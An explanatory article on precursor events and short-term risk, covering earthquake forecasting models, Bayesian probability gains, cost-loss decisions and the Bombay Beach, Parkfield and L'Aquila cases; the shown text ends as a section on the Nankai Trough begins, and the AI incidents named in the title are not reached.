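# Warning of smaller disasters before a rare catastrophe: earthquakes, engineered systems and AI incidents

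## How a smaller event changes the odds of a larger one

A precursor is a smaller event that raises the probability of a larger one, or reveals that the probability was already higher than people thought. Seismologists use the idea for moderate earthquakes that come before great ones. Nuclear regulators use it for equipment failures that stop short of damaging the reactor, and aviation authorities use it for aircraft that pass too close to each other. Researchers who track AI incidents have begun to ask whether it applies there too. Most precursors do little damage, but one that does enough to need its own warning is an intermediate hazard. The US Geological Survey (USGS) gives the example of the magnitude 7.3 earthquake off Japan in March 2011, which counted as the main event of its sequence until the magnitude 9.1 earthquake and tsunami two days later.

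Nobody can reliably say in advance which earthquake will turn out like that one, but forecasters can give a probability. After the L'Aquila earthquake of 2009, the Italian authorities appointed ten geoscientists to the International Commission on Earthquake Forecasting. Its report, *Operational Earthquake Forecasting* (2011), distinguishes predictions from forecasts. A prediction is a statement that an earthquake will or will not occur in a given area, period and magnitude range, while a forecast gives a probability between zero and one. An advisory is a type of forecast, used to tell the public that a danger is temporarily higher than normal without predicting that the event will happen.

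### Cause, symptom or sample

A small event may help to cause a larger one. When a fault slips, it changes the stress in the surrounding rock, and some neighbouring faults then fail sooner than they otherwise would have. Most of the earthquakes that follow are smaller than the first, and seismologists call them aftershocks. If one is larger, which happens occasionally, they call it the mainshock and the earlier event a foreshock. A foreshock can therefore be identified only after the larger earthquake has happened.

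The usual statistical description of this process is the Epidemic-Type Aftershock Sequence model, or ETAS. Zhuang and Sornette (2026), in *How to quantify earthquake predictability?*, write the rate of earthquakes at time t as

λ(t) = μ + Σ κ(mᵢ) g(t − tᵢ)

Here μ is the background rate, and the sum runs over all past earthquakes. The term κ grows exponentially with the magnitude of the past earthquake, and g shrinks with the time since it. The model draws each new earthquake's magnitude at random from the same distribution, in which earthquakes become about ten times rarer with each unit of magnitude. A magnitude 5 earthquake therefore sets off a burst of mostly small earthquakes, with a slim chance that one exceeds magnitude 5.

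The added risk of a larger earthquake fades quickly after a smaller one. In Southern California, the chance that a larger earthquake will follow at the same place is 1.5% within one hour and 6% within three days, according to *Earthquake Information*, a page from the regional earthquake data centre (SCEDC). A quarter of the three-day risk therefore falls in the first hour. Because the extra risk after a smaller event is temporary, the alert should be too.

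The small event may instead be a symptom of a process already under way. Slow slip on a fault, or fluid moving through the rock, can set off small earthquakes for days or weeks before the large rupture. In that case, the same process produces all the earthquakes, and the small ones do not cause the large one. Prabowo, Lippiello and colleagues (2026), in *Is the Number of Foreshocks Underestimated?*, call the triggering account "bottom-up" and this one "top-down". They regard the question as open, since both accounts reproduce much of the observed record and a real sequence may mix the two. An alert for a symptom should last as long as the underlying process does, so the process has to be measurable.

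The two accounts also differ on whether foreshocks indicate how large the coming earthquake will be. If foreshocks merely trigger later earthquakes, the magnitude of the next one is independent of them. If they are signs that a large rupture is being prepared, a larger rupture might have a wider or busier patch of foreshocks. The evidence leans towards triggering. *Foreshocks Explained by Cascades of Triggered Seismicity*, an early statement of the triggering case, reports that the change in activity before a mainshock does not depend on the mainshock's magnitude. Chen and Shearer (2014), who examined 64 Californian mainshocks of magnitude 5 and above, found that the area of the foreshocks was related to the size of the largest foreshock and only weakly to that of the mainshock. Zhuang and Sornette attribute many of the contrary findings to choices of method. But method can also bias results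 the other way. In tests on synthetic catalogues, Prabowo and colleagues found that the standard way of sorting earthquakes into clusters undercounts foreshocks, especially small ones.

A smaller event can also come from the same system that produces the larger one, without causing it. This is usually true of a near miss, an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. An air traffic system produces close passes between airliners at some standing rate, and a fraction of them end in collision, but one close pass does not cause a collision the next month. Tamuz (2004), in *Understanding Accident Precursors*, describes a long-held assumption in engineering that only chance separates a near accident from an accident. One of the cases there involves the Aviation Safety Reporting System, a confidential scheme that NASA manages for American pilots and controllers. Skilled pilots reported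 that they had almost lost control in the turbulent wake of a Boeing 757, although they were following at the prescribed distance. The reports never reached the officials who could have acted on them, and the problem was not corrected until after several wake-turbulence accidents.

A week-long alert would have been useless against the wake of a 757, which was no worse in the days after an incident report than in the days before, and would have been just as bad a year later. A constant failure rate calls for a lasting change to whatever sets it. Until someone makes that change, the danger stays the same, whether or not there has been a recent incident.

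### From thirty years to one week

Long-run probabilities usually cover decades. Japanese officials, for example, have quoted an 80% chance of a great earthquake in the Nankai Trough within 30 years. That figure is hard to compare with a one-week advisory until someone converts it to a one-week probability.

The simplest conversion supposes that events arrive at random at a constant average rate, which statisticians call a Poisson process. The chance of at least one event in a given time is then

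P = 1 − exp(−rate × time)

where exp(−x) is the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power −x. Solving for the rate gives

rate = −ln(1 − 0.80) / 30 ≈ 0.054 a year

or one event every 19 years or so, the recurrence interval. For a single week,

P = 1 − exp(−0.054 / 52) ≈ 0.001

which is 0.1%. Simply dividing 80% by the number of weeks in thirty years gives 0.05%, half the right answer. The 80% is the chance of *at least one* event, and at this rate thirty years would bring 1.6 events on average; plain division loses the repeats.

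Suppose now that a moderate earthquake makes the coming week ten times as dangerous as usual. The probability gain, meaning the near-term probability divided by the normal probability for the same length of time, is 10, and 0.1% becomes 1%. (This multiplication works only while the probabilities are small. Ten times 80% is nonsense, and for long periods one has to multiply the rate.)

*Prospects for Operational Earthquake Forecasting* (Jordan, 2010) gives much larger short-term gains, of 100 to 1,000, in some situations. According to *Long- and Short-Term Earthquake Forecasts during the Tohoku Sequence* (2012), the forecast rate just before the great Japanese earthquake of 2011 was about 100 times the long-term rate. But the starting probabilities are tiny, and the International Commission on Earthquake Forecasting found that short-term probabilities typically stay below 1% a day.

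A constant earthquake rate is a simplification. Over days it is wrong because earthquakes cluster, and without clustering a smaller earthquake would barely raise the odds of a larger one. Over decades it may be wrong because a fault that has just slipped needs time to build up strain again, so its chance of rupture should start low and grow. Renewal models allow for this by making the probability depend on the date of the last rupture. In California they improved on the constant rate by a factor of about 1.7, according to *A Prospect of Earthquake Prediction Research* (2013). An error of that size would put the 1% above somewhere between 0.6% and 1.7%, which would change few decisions. Faults also rupture at irregular intervals. At Parkfield, on the San Andreas fault, government seismologists used an average interval of 22 years to estimate, with 95% confidence, that the next magnitude 6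 earthquake would come before January 1993, but it came in 2004.

### Why most precursors lead to nothing

The gain has to come from records, and Bayes' rule gives the route from the records to a probability. In words, the chance of a major event after a signal equals the share of major events that have the signal beforehand, times the normal chance of a major event, divided by how often the signal turns up at all. With M for the major event and S for the signal:

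P(M | S) = P(S | M) × P(M) / P(S)

Dividing both sides by P(M) shows that the probability gain is simply P(S | M) / P(S).

In an invented example, the weekly chance of a major earthquake is 0.1%, as above, half of all major earthquakes have a moderate one in the week before, and moderate earthquakes occur in 5% of all weeks. The gain is 0.5 / 0.05, or 10. A thousand years contain about 52,000 weeks, so we would expect about 52 major earthquakes, 26 of them with a precursor. But there would be about 2,600 weeks with a moderate earthquake, and about 99% of them would not be followed by a major one in the next week.

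In California, Chen and Shearer found at least one foreshock within two days and 5 km for 53% of the mainshocks they studied, but only a small fraction of the small clusters they examined led to a larger earthquake. USGS puts the chance that an earthquake is followed by a larger one nearby within a week at about 5%, including successors that are only slightly larger. SCEDC puts the chance of one a full magnitude unit larger within three days at 1%. This difference is easy to miss in hindsight because, as Zhuang and Sornette point out, an earthquake is called a "foreshock" only after the larger one has happened.

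The share of mainshocks with foreshocks is disputed. A 2019 analysis by Trugman and Ross put it as high as 72% in Southern California. *On the statistical significance of foreshock sequences in Southern California* (2020) reassessed that work and found significantly raised activity before only 15 of 46 mainshocks, or 33%. Ordinary fluctuations in background activity could explain all but 18% of the sequences. This share is the numerator in the calculation of the gain, so replacing 50% with 18% in the invented example lowers the gain from 10 to 3.6.

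How often a signal appears limits how much it can raise the probability. A signal that appears in one week out of twenty can raise it at most twentyfold, even if it came before every major earthquake on record. A larger increase requires a rarer signal or several signals together. *A Prospect of Earthquake Prediction Research* discusses Utsu and Aki's result, from around 1980, that the gains of separate signals roughly multiply, so two independent signals with a gain of 10 each would raise a probability of 0.1% to about 10%. Such signals are hard to find. By the time the Commission reported, the search for a signal that reliably predicts an earthquake had produced no successful short-term prediction scheme.

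Bayes' rule handles near misses as well, but there the unknown is the state of the system. Suppose an inspector gives a new flight procedure a 10% chance of having a serious flaw. With the flaw, a near miss in the first year is 90% likely; without it, 10%. One near miss in that year raises the chance of a flaw to

(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 50%

The incident has raised the inspector's estimate of the danger, though the procedure is as dangerous as it was the day before. The estimate comes down if somebody removes the flaw or if years go by without another incident, but it does not fade in three days.

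AIHA, an American association for workplace health, summarises research in which people were much more likely to find near misses reassuring than alarming. The researchers distinguish "resilient" near misses, in which good protection prevented the accident, from "vulnerable" ones, in which luck prevented it. Reassurance is sometimes reasonable. If a sound system would produce the same near miss about as often as a flawed one, the event should barely change the estimated odds of a larger accident. A rise in reports is also not enough to show that a system has become more dangerous. Tamuz notes that when reporting is voluntary, the number of reports can rise or fall without any reliable link to safety.

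### What a one-per-cent chance justifies

Somebody still has to decide what to do about 1%. Weather forecasters have a rule for this, which Richardson, in *Predictability and economic value*, derives in a few lines. A precaution costs C whether or not the event comes. Doing nothing costs L if the event comes and nothing otherwise, so on average it costs p × L, where p is the probability. The precaution pays when

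p > C / L

that is, when the probability exceeds the cost of the precaution divided by the loss it prevents.

Suppose a coastal town has a 0.1% chance of a major earthquake in an ordinary week, but a 1% chance this week (all figures are invented). Its hospital can test the generators and secure heavy equipment for $20,000, which would prevent $10 million of losses if the earthquake struck. This is worth doing when the chance of an earthquake is above 0.2%. The expected saving is $10,000 in an ordinary week, half the cost, and $100,000 this week, five times the cost. Evacuating the whole town for the week would cost $200 million and prevent $2 billion of losses, counting deaths at some agreed value. That is worth doing only when the chance is above 10%. At 1%, the expected saving is $20 million, a tenth of the cost.

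The threshold depends on who has to act. Among the weather decisions that Richardson lists, C/L is 0.03 for drying raisins and 0.125 for gritting winter roads, so a single official threshold could not suit both users. Richardson acknowledges that the rule is limited because it puts every consequence into numbers and assumes a user who cares only about the average over many occasions. A family that could permanently lose its house in a single event may sensibly act at a lower probability. The forecast also has to be reliable, meaning that events given a 1% chance happen about one time in a hundred, which is hard to check for earthquakes that come decades apart.

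A hospital that follows the rule will test its generators about a hundred times for every earthquake that arrives in an advisory week. The other ninety-nine tests are not strictly false alarms, because the notices gave only a 1% chance of an earthquake. The International Commission on Earthquake Forecasting points out that officials who turn such low probabilities into yes-or-no predictions will have a high rate of either false alarms or missed earthquakes, wherever they set the trigger.

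The benefit of fixing a persistent flaw has to be calculated over years. A flaw that causes an average of 0.05 accidents a year can be expected to cause one in twenty years of service, so a permanent fix is worth any price up to the full loss from one accident. The risk in any single week is only about 0.1%, so an operator who considered each week separately would never find a reason to pay for the repair.

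## Foreshock probabilities in California and at L'Aquila

In March 2009, officials worried about swarms of small earthquakes at Bombay Beach, a settlement near the end of the San Andreas fault in Southern California, and at L'Aquila, a city in central Italy. At both places, a major earthquake in the next few days was much more likely than usual but still very unlikely. California's scientific advisers told the state's emergency managers that the probability was 1 to 5%. In Italy, an official said on television that there was no danger. No larger earthquake followed at Bombay Beach, but on 6 April one struck L'Aquila and killed more than 300 people.

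### Foreshock or background earthquake

Nobody could get the Californian figure by counting past cases, because the southern end of the San Andreas fault has not had a major earthquake since about 1680. Agnew and Jones (1991), in *Prediction probabilities from foreshocks*, found a way round this. They sorted the earthquakes near a fault into mainshocks (C), foreshocks (F), which always lead to a mainshock, and background earthquakes (B), which never do. Since nobody can tell F from B at the time, the chance that a mainshock is coming is the share of foreshocks among all such small earthquakes:

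P(C | F or B) = P(F) / (P(F) + P(B))

P(B) comes from the local earthquake catalogue. P(F) is harder, because there are no recorded foreshocks to count on a fault that has been quiet for three centuries. But the rate of foreshocks must equal the rate of mainshocks times the fraction of mainshocks that have foreshocks, so

P(C | F or B) = P(F | C) × P(C) / (P(F | C) × P(C) + P(B))

This is Bayes' rule again, with the frequency of the signal split into foreshocks and background earthquakes. P(C) comes from geological estimates of how often the fault ruptures, and P(F | C) comes from earthquakes on other faults. In *A Reevaluation of the Seismicity Alert Probabilities at Parkfield, California*, Michael and Jones (1995) counted foreshocks in the three days before 17 of 33 Californian earthquakes of magnitude 5 and above on faults that slip sideways, like the San Andreas. Agnew and Jones assumed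 that half of all mainshocks have a foreshock within three units of their magnitude, and that foreshocks of every size in that range are equally common. A sixth of mainshocks would then have a foreshock in any given unit of that range. Most of the evidence for these assumptions comes from moderate earthquakes, but the formula applies them to great ones.

A small earthquake indicates a higher chance of a major one if the fault is usually quiet or has a high long-run probability of a major earthquake. Agnew and Jones calculated how large an earthquake would have to be to indicate a 1% chance of a major San Andreas earthquake within three days. The threshold was magnitude 3.6 on the Carrizo Plain and 5.3 in San Gorgonio Pass.

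### Bombay Beach

The 2009 swarm had more than 50 earthquakes, and the largest, on 24 March, was a magnitude 4.8. According to the International Commission on Earthquake Forecasting, no earthquake that large had occurred within 10 km of that end of the fault since instrumental records began in 1932. The long-run chance of an earthquake of magnitude 7 or more on this segment was 24% in 30 years, a rate of 0.0091 a year.

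Those figures are enough for a rough version of the calculation. (The background rate here is cruder than anything the advisers would have used.) Take only earthquakes between magnitude 4.8 and 4.9. A sixtieth of mainshocks should have a foreshock in that narrow band, and perhaps half of those would be near the southern half of the segment, where the swarm was. That makes 0.0091 / 60 / 2, or 0.000076 foreshocks a year. For the background, one earthquake of magnitude 4.8 or more in 77 years is 0.013 a year, of which about a fifth should be below 4.9, giving 0.0027 a year. Then

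P = 0.000076 / (0.000076 + 0.0027) ≈ 0.03

or 3%. If the true background rate were twice as high, the answer would be 1.4%. A background rate that rests on one earthquake could easily be wrong by that much.

The California Earthquake Prediction Evaluation Council, a panel of experts that advises the state, met by telephone three and a half hours after the magnitude 4.8 earthquake. It told the emergency agency that the swarm might have raised the chance of a major San Andreas earthquake to between 1 and 5% over several days, and that the danger would fade quickly. That range was about 100 to 500 times the usual chance over the same length of time.

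The council was following a protocol from 1991. A working group had drawn it up for the southernmost 200 km of the fault, where, according to *Short-term earthquake hazard assessment for the San Andreas Fault in southern California* (1991), between 1 and 1.5 million people lived in the zone of severe shaking. The protocol has four levels, and the Commission's report gives their use over nearly twenty years:

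| Level | Chance of magnitude 7 or more within three days | Use, 1991 to about 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| A | above 25% | never |
| B | 5–25% | twice |
| C | 1–5% | about ten times |
| D | 0.1–1% | common, no formal alert |

Level B came into use in April 1992, after a magnitude 6.1 earthquake at Joshua Tree, 8 km from the San Andreas. The state announced a 5 to 25% chance of a major earthquake and recommended that local authorities respond. Two months later a magnitude 7.3 earthquake struck at Landers, but on other faults. Jordan and Jones (2010), who both sat on the council, write that officials then planned for a magnitude 6 within 3 km of certain parts of the San Andreas. If one occurred, the state would act as though there were a one-in-four chance of a great earthquake. The governor recorded a video message in advance, and officials made plans to deploy the National Guard. The arrangement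 stayed in place for five years and was not needed.

Not all the alerts reached the public. In 2001 a smaller swarm at Bombay Beach, whose largest earthquake was magnitude 4.1, led the state to issue a formal advisory, which hardly anyone noticed. The larger and closer earthquake of 2009 led to no public advisory, although seismological organisations received hundreds of inquiries within hours. The council's notice took a full day to reach the emergency agency's own field offices.

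### How far the inputs can move the answer

The formula's accuracy depends on its inputs, and at Parkfield, on a central stretch of the San Andreas fault, different inputs gave very different probabilities. Under the 1987 alert plan, a magnitude 4.5 earthquake beneath Middle Mountain meant at least a 37% chance of the expected magnitude 6 within three days. Alerts at that level went out in October 1992 and November 1993, and no mainshock followed either. When Michael and Jones recalculated the probability in 1995, they got 4%, 7% or 13% for the same magnitude 4.5, depending on how large an area around Middle Mountain they included.

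The fall was partly due to a lower long-run probability. The old plan had used 15% a year, but the date by which it had forecast the next earthquake had since passed, and newer models gave about 10%. A model that ignored the time since the last rupture would have given 4%. There had also been more background earthquakes since 1992, which made any given earthquake less likely to be a foreshock.

The other large change was to the assumed rate of foreshocks. Two of the previous four Parkfield earthquakes had followed a magnitude 5 foreshock, so the 1987 plan assumed that half of all Parkfield earthquakes would. Across California, the share is about 15%. Michael and Jones calculated that if Parkfield matched the California average, there would be an 11% chance of two or more such foreshocks in four earthquakes, and they decided that this was too weak a reason to treat Parkfield differently. They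 also rejected the smallest alert area, because it relied on the next sequence starting where the last two had. The 2004 earthquake started at the opposite end of the segment and had no magnitude 5 foreshock.

A large earthquake nearby can change two inputs to the foreshock probability. *Foreshocks, aftershocks, and earthquake probabilities* (Jones, 1994) considers the San Andreas fault after the Landers earthquake. Aftershocks add to the background seismicity, so any one small earthquake is less likely to be a foreshock. But the Landers rupture may also have increased the stress on the San Andreas, which would raise P(C). The two effects partly cancel, and the first fades as aftershocks become less frequent.

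### The same earthquake from aftershock statistics

There is another way to calculate the probability, which uses no information about faults. It combines two old regularities. By the Omori law, the rate of aftershocks falls roughly in inverse proportion to the time since the mainshock, so there are about a tenth as many on the tenth day as on the first. The Gutenberg–Richter law is the roughly tenfold drop in numbers with each unit of magnitude that ETAS also uses. Reasenberg and Jones joined the two in 1989, on the view that foreshocks trigger their mainshocks. After an earthquake of magnitude M₀, the daily rate of earthquakes of magnitude M or more is

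rate(t) = 10^(a + b(M₀ − M)) / (t + c)^p

where t is the time in days. Their average values for California were a = −1.67, b = 0.91, c = 0.05 and p = 1.08. For Bombay Beach, M₀ is 4.8 and M is 7, so the top of the fraction is 10^(−1.67 − 0.91 × 2.2), or 0.00021. Adding up the bottom over three days multiplies this by 4.45, which gives 0.0009, or 0.09%.

According to the equation, more than a third of the three-day risk had already passed by the time the council met in 2009, and about four-fifths had passed by the time its notice reached the field offices.

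*Fundamental questions of earthquake statistics* (Michael, 2012) compares this 0.09% with the 4% that Agnew and Jones's method gives for the same earthquake. Both methods were respected and in use, but the second estimate is more than forty times the first.

Michael traced the disagreement to the Gutenberg–Richter law. Under this law, earthquakes become ten times rarer with each unit of magnitude, so one earthquake of magnitude 4.8 in 77 years would imply one of magnitude 7 about every 12,000 years. The long-run estimate for the segment implies one about every 110 years. If that estimate is right, this stretch of fault has roughly a hundred times more large earthquakes than its small ones would suggest. Seismologists who accept such a mismatch say that the fault has "characteristic" earthquakes, meaning that it stays fairly quiet and then ruptures along its whole length. The Gutenberg–Richter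 law holds well over large regions, but Michael points out that it could fail on a single fault, or in a small area if large ruptures tend to start in places with few small earthquakes.

Michael then built a model that could use either assumption with the same inputs. In an ordinary three-day period, the chance of a magnitude 7 earthquake on this part of the fault was 0.01%. After the magnitude 4.8, it was 0.035% if the Gutenberg–Richter law held on the fault and 1.3% if the fault had characteristic earthquakes. On California's scale, 1.3% is a Level C alert and 0.035% is too low for any alert level. Whether the state should have been on alert in March 2009 therefore depended on an unsettled question about faults that more data from the swarm could not have answered.

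For smaller increases in magnitude, the aftershock equation can be checked against earthquake records, and its estimates are somewhat high. It gives about a 9% chance that an earthquake will be followed by a larger one within three days. *Foreshocks and time-dependent earthquake hazard assessment in southern California* (Jones, 1985) found a 6% chance within five days and 10 km. *Towards a New Zealand model for short term earthquake probability* also notes reports of fewer foreshocks than this kind of model predicts.

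### Joining aftershocks to faults

ETAS, the clustering model described earlier, extends the aftershock equation by letting every aftershock set off aftershocks of its own. It can model a long sequence with several large earthquakes, but its basic form still doesn't account for the locations of geological faults. The Commission criticised the USGS for this omission in its hourly maps of the chance of strong shaking in California, published from 2005. In these maps, a small earthquake raised the probability by the same amount whether or not it was next to a major fault.

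UCERF3-ETAS, which Field and colleagues published in 2017, combines ETAS with UCERF3, the third statewide forecast of how often each Californian fault ruptures. It starts from the earthquakes that have already happened and simulates thousands of possible continuations. In each one, earthquakes trigger others according to ETAS, and some of these rupture a mapped fault, with a probability that depends on the fault's long-run rate and on how recently it last slipped. The forecast probability of a given earthquake is the fraction of simulations in which it occurs. The time since the last rupture turned out to be essential because triggering is strongest close to the first earthquake. Without that term, the simulations would keep rupturing the fault that had just ruptured.

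This improves on a map without faults, and researchers ran the model during the 2019 earthquakes at Ridgecrest, in the Californian desert. But it does not settle Michael's question, because the ratio of large to small earthquakes on each fault is an assumed input to the model.

If slow slip or moving fluid drives a swarm, the Omori law is a poor guide to when it will stop. Bombay Beach had another swarm in September 2016, with more than 200 earthquakes according to the Water News Network. *Bombay Beach event demonstrates difficulties in earthquake swarm forecasting* (2017) describes how Andrea Llenos of the USGS compared it with earlier swarms. The 2001 swarm had lasted a day or two and the 2009 swarm about a week, and swarms elsewhere have gone on for months. After a normal mainshock, forecasters can tell the public that the danger will decline, but in 2016 they had to say that it might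 rise or fall over the coming week, depending on what the swarm did. This time the USGS gave the public the full range of estimates for the chance of a magnitude 7 earthquake on the southern San Andreas that week, from 1 in 3,000 to 1 in 100. Most of that range came from the disagreement between models that Michael had described.

The USGS now routinely publishes forecasts for ordinary earthquake sequences, without anyone having to convene a council first. After an earthquake of magnitude 5 or more in the United States, it posts a forecast on the web page for that earthquake. The forecast gives the chance of at least one further earthquake above each of several magnitudes in the next day, week, month and year, and the range of how many to expect. Forecasters update it as the sequence develops.

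### L'Aquila, January to April 2009

Small earthquakes became more frequent around L'Aquila in January 2009. People felt many of them, and some schools evacuated. Giampaolo Giuliani, a local laboratory technician, made a series of predictions from measurements of radon, a radioactive gas that seeps out of the ground. At least two of them, on 17 February and 30 March, were false alarms, and the Commission found no evidence that he had given the authorities a valid prediction of the main earthquake. But his predictions alarmed many people, and officials felt they had to respond.

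A magnitude 4.1 earthquake, the largest so far, struck on 30 March. Guido Bertolaso, the head of the national Civil Protection Department, called a meeting of experts in L'Aquila for the next day. In a telephone call that investigators recorded for another case, he described the meeting as a media operation meant to calm the public.

The Major Risks Commission, which held the meeting, advises the Italian government on hazards. Enzo Boschi, the head of the national geophysics institute, said at the meeting that a large earthquake was unlikely but that nobody could rule it out. The meeting's conclusion exists in two English versions. In the International Commission's report, there was no reason to say that a sequence of small earthquakes "can be considered a sure precursor of a strong event". Jordan and Jones leave out the word "sure". The conclusion is correct with that word included, since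 most such sequences are not followed by a large earthquake. Few seismologists would have agreed with the shorter version, which denies that the swarm had any bearing on the risk.

The public heard a simpler message from Bernardo De Bernardinis, Bertolaso's deputy, in a television interview shortly before the meeting. He said scientists had told him there was no danger because the small earthquakes were continuously discharging energy, and he agreed with the interviewer that people could relax over a glass of wine. The physics was wrong, because a few months of small tremors release almost none of the energy of a large earthquake. An earthquake of magnitude 6.3 releases about 2,000 times as much energy as one of magnitude 4.1.

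Two more earthquakes, of magnitude 3.9 and 3.5, shook the city within a few hours on the night of 5 April. The magnitude 6.3 earthquake struck at 3:32 the next morning. Besides the deaths, it injured at least 1,500 people, forced more than 65,000 from their homes, and destroyed about 20,000 buildings or made them uninhabitable.

### Three rulings

In October 2012 a court in L'Aquila found De Bernardinis and six of the experts from the meeting guilty of manslaughter and sentenced each to six years in prison. Many scientists abroad protested that Italy was punishing seismologists for failing to predict an earthquake. The judge, Marco Billi, denied this. He held that the seven had assessed the risk superficially and given the public vague and misleading information. Relatives had testified that families in L'Aquila used to spend the night outdoors after a strong tremor. Billi concluded that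 the reassurance had persuaded 29 of the victims to stay inside.

In November 2014 the appeal court acquitted the six experts, holding that they should be judged by the science of the time and were not responsible for what an official had told the press. It upheld De Bernardinis's conviction for some of the deaths and reduced his sentence to two years, suspended. His claim about the discharge of energy had no scientific basis and had reassured people who then died. The Court of Cassation, Italy's highest court for criminal cases, confirmed both outcomes in November 2015.

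Under the final legal position, experts can say that a large earthquake is unlikely without being liable if one then occurs. The official who turned "unlikely" into "no danger" was held liable. The experts were not, although they had let him speak for them and did not publicly correct him in the six days before the earthquake. In California, any such statement could be checked against a written estimate from the state's council, but nobody had quantified the risk at L'Aquila.

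### What the probability was, and what it would have justified

The equation of Reasenberg and Jones, with its Californian averages, could have given a probability for L'Aquila. The mainshock of 6 April, at magnitude 6.3, was 2.2 units larger than the magnitude 4.1 earthquake of 30 March. This is the same as the difference between 4.8 and 7 at Bombay Beach, so the equation gives the same 0.09% for three days, and 0.11% for a week. On the local magnitude scale, which seismologists used for the smaller earthquake, the mainshock was only a 5.9, which would raise the weekly figure to about 0.25%. These figures are only a rough guide, because the sequence was Italian. The method of Agnew and Jones would have been hard to use. The fault that broke was only roughly mapped and was missing from the national database of earthquake sources, so there was no long-run probability to put into the formula.

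Van Stiphout, Wiemer and Marzocchi (2010), in *When are mitigation actions warranted*, examined whether a chance of that size would have justified evacuation. They used a fuller version of the cost-loss rule, combining the changing probability of an earthquake with estimates of the damage and comparing the result with the cost of evacuation. They concluded that evacuation is rarely cost-effective and that it makes more sense to concentrate on the weakest buildings and those on the poorest soil, where occupants are most likely to die and there are fewer people to move.

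Evacuation can be worthwhile if the starting probability is higher. Herrmann, Zechar and Wiemer (2016), in *Communicating Time-Varying Seismic Risk during an Earthquake Sequence*, applied the same approach to a hypothetical magnitude 6.6 earthquake at Basel, Switzerland. They found that evacuating parts of the city centre would be worthwhile if a foreshock of magnitude 5.5 or more came first.

Gulia, Tormann and colleagues (2016), in *Short-term probabilistic earthquake risk assessment considering time-dependent b-values*, reanalysed L'Aquila and reached the opposite conclusion about evacuation. They studied b, the slope in the Gutenberg–Richter law, which is lower when a larger share of earthquakes are big. The value of b had fallen before the L'Aquila mainshock. Accounting for this raised the estimated probability of a magnitude 6.3 earthquake to fifty times what the number of small earthquakes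 alone would suggest, enough to pass the threshold for a short evacuation.

Small changes in b have such large effects because forecasters have to extrapolate over a wide range of magnitudes. The catalogue at L'Aquila was complete down to about magnitude 1.5, which is 4.8 units below the mainshock. A fall in b from 1.0 to 0.65 multiplies the expected number of magnitude 6.3 earthquakes by 10^(0.35 × 4.8), or about 48. An error of 0.1 in b changes that number by a factor of about three. The researchers also made the calculation retrospectively, for a sequence they knew had ended in disaster, so it cannot show how often the same method would have led to an unnecessary evacuation.

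### Telling foreshocks from aftershocks

In 2019 Gulia and Wiemer proposed a rule that could run in real time. After a strong earthquake, seismologists would compare b near the ruptured fault with its earlier value. A rise of 10% or more would give a green light, meaning normal aftershocks. A fall of 10% or more would give a red light, meaning a larger earthquake was probably coming. Anything in between would be yellow. They reported that the rule had classified 58 past sequences with 95% accuracy.

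If it worked, the rule would separate F from B before the mainshock, which Agnew and Jones had assumed was impossible. But in a typical sample, a rule that always answered "aftershocks" would also be about 95% accurate, because only about 5% of earthquakes are followed by a larger one. The better test is how accurate the rule is on the rare sequences that do lead to a larger earthquake.

In 2020, Dascher-Cousineau, Lay and Brodsky tested the rule on two such cases. At Ridgecrest in July 2019, a magnitude 6.4 earthquake came a day before a magnitude 7.1, and in Puerto Rico in January 2020, a magnitude 6.4 followed days of smaller earthquakes. At Ridgecrest, the rule indicated raised danger after the first earthquake, but the result depended heavily on the analysts' choices, such as which earthquakes to include and how soon to start counting. When they repeated the calculation over a range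 of reasonable choices, the most common result was ambiguous. In Puerto Rico, b fell before the largest earthquake, as the theory requires, but then stayed low, so the red light for a still larger earthquake would have stayed on.

The most important of those choices is how to handle small earthquakes missing from the catalogue. In the hours after a strong earthquake, its shaking prevents instruments from detecting many smaller ones. Leaving these out makes b look lower than it is, so a red light becomes more likely just when officials would be watching for one. A red light is poor grounds for an evacuation until the procedure has been fixed in advance and tested on sequences whose outcome is still unknown.

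### Publishing a probability that is nearly always small

The International Commission had reported to the Italian government before any of the trials began. It recommended that the public have an open, authoritative, scientific, consistent and timely source of information about short-term probabilities. Forecasts should come from models that are updated regularly, tested against past earthquakes and then tested continuously against new ones. Authorities should standardise their alert procedures and set the thresholds beforehand, using costs and benefits where they can. The Commission also criticised California, where the council often relied on informal estimates and the need to arrange a conference call led to late and inconsistent alerts.

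After L'Aquila, critics of making such forecasts public called them ineffective, distracting and dangerous, the Los Alamos Daily Post reported. Wang and Rogers argued in 2014 that preparedness should not rise and fall from week to week. A family can do little more about a 0.1% chance than about a 0.001% chance, and an official who announces a hundredfold increase in risk may cause panic one month and be ignored the next. Weekly forecasts might also divert attention and money from making buildings stronger.

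Jordan, Marzocchi and colleagues (2014), in *Operational earthquake forecasting can enhance earthquake preparedness*, replied that people and organisations constantly make decisions about earthquakes, over periods from days to decades, and should have the best available information for each. They wanted short-term forecasts published alongside long-term ones. They admitted that the uncertainties are hard to explain, but concluded that "not communicating is hardly an option" (quoted in *Experts defend operational earthquake forecasting*, 2014).

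L'Aquila supports that last point. When the authorities there declined to give a probability, the public still had Giuliani's forecasts. Jordan and Jones describe a similar problem in California, where large earthquakes are often followed by a rumour that seismologists know another is coming and are hiding it to prevent panic. An official denial only strengthens the rumour, whereas a forecast that anyone can look up on any day makes it less believable. They also suggest that regular notices would give people a greater sense of control, but the evidence for this is indirect, since it comes from studies of trauma in general.

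The critics have a stronger case on practical benefit. The national geophysics institute produced daily aftershock forecasts starting the morning after the L'Aquila earthquake, and later tests showed that they tracked the aftershocks reliably. This is good evidence for forecasting after a large earthquake, when the probabilities are high. But the Commission conceded that nobody had convincingly shown that short-term forecasts add value over long-term ones in the weeks before a large earthquake.

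The national hazard map of 2004 had already placed L'Aquila among the most dangerous areas in Italy. Both sides support strict building codes and the strengthening of old buildings, which the Commission considered the most effective protection a community can have. These measures also work when there is no warning. Jordan and Jones cite the Haiti earthquake of January 2010, one of the deadliest on record, for which nobody has reported any foreshocks.

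## The Nankai Trough: a 30-year probability and a one-week advisory

Off the south coast of Japan, the Philippine Sea plate slides beneath the plate that carries the land. The boundary meets the seabed along the Nankai Trough, which runs from Suruga Bay, south-west of Tokyo, to the sea off Kyushu. The descending plate drags down the edge of the upper one until the contact gives way and the edge springs back, causing a great earthquake and a tsunami. According to Science Japan's *Nankai Trough megaquake* (2025), this has happened at least nine times since 684, generally at intervals of 100 to 150 years. The most recent were a pair of earthquakes in 1944 and 1946.

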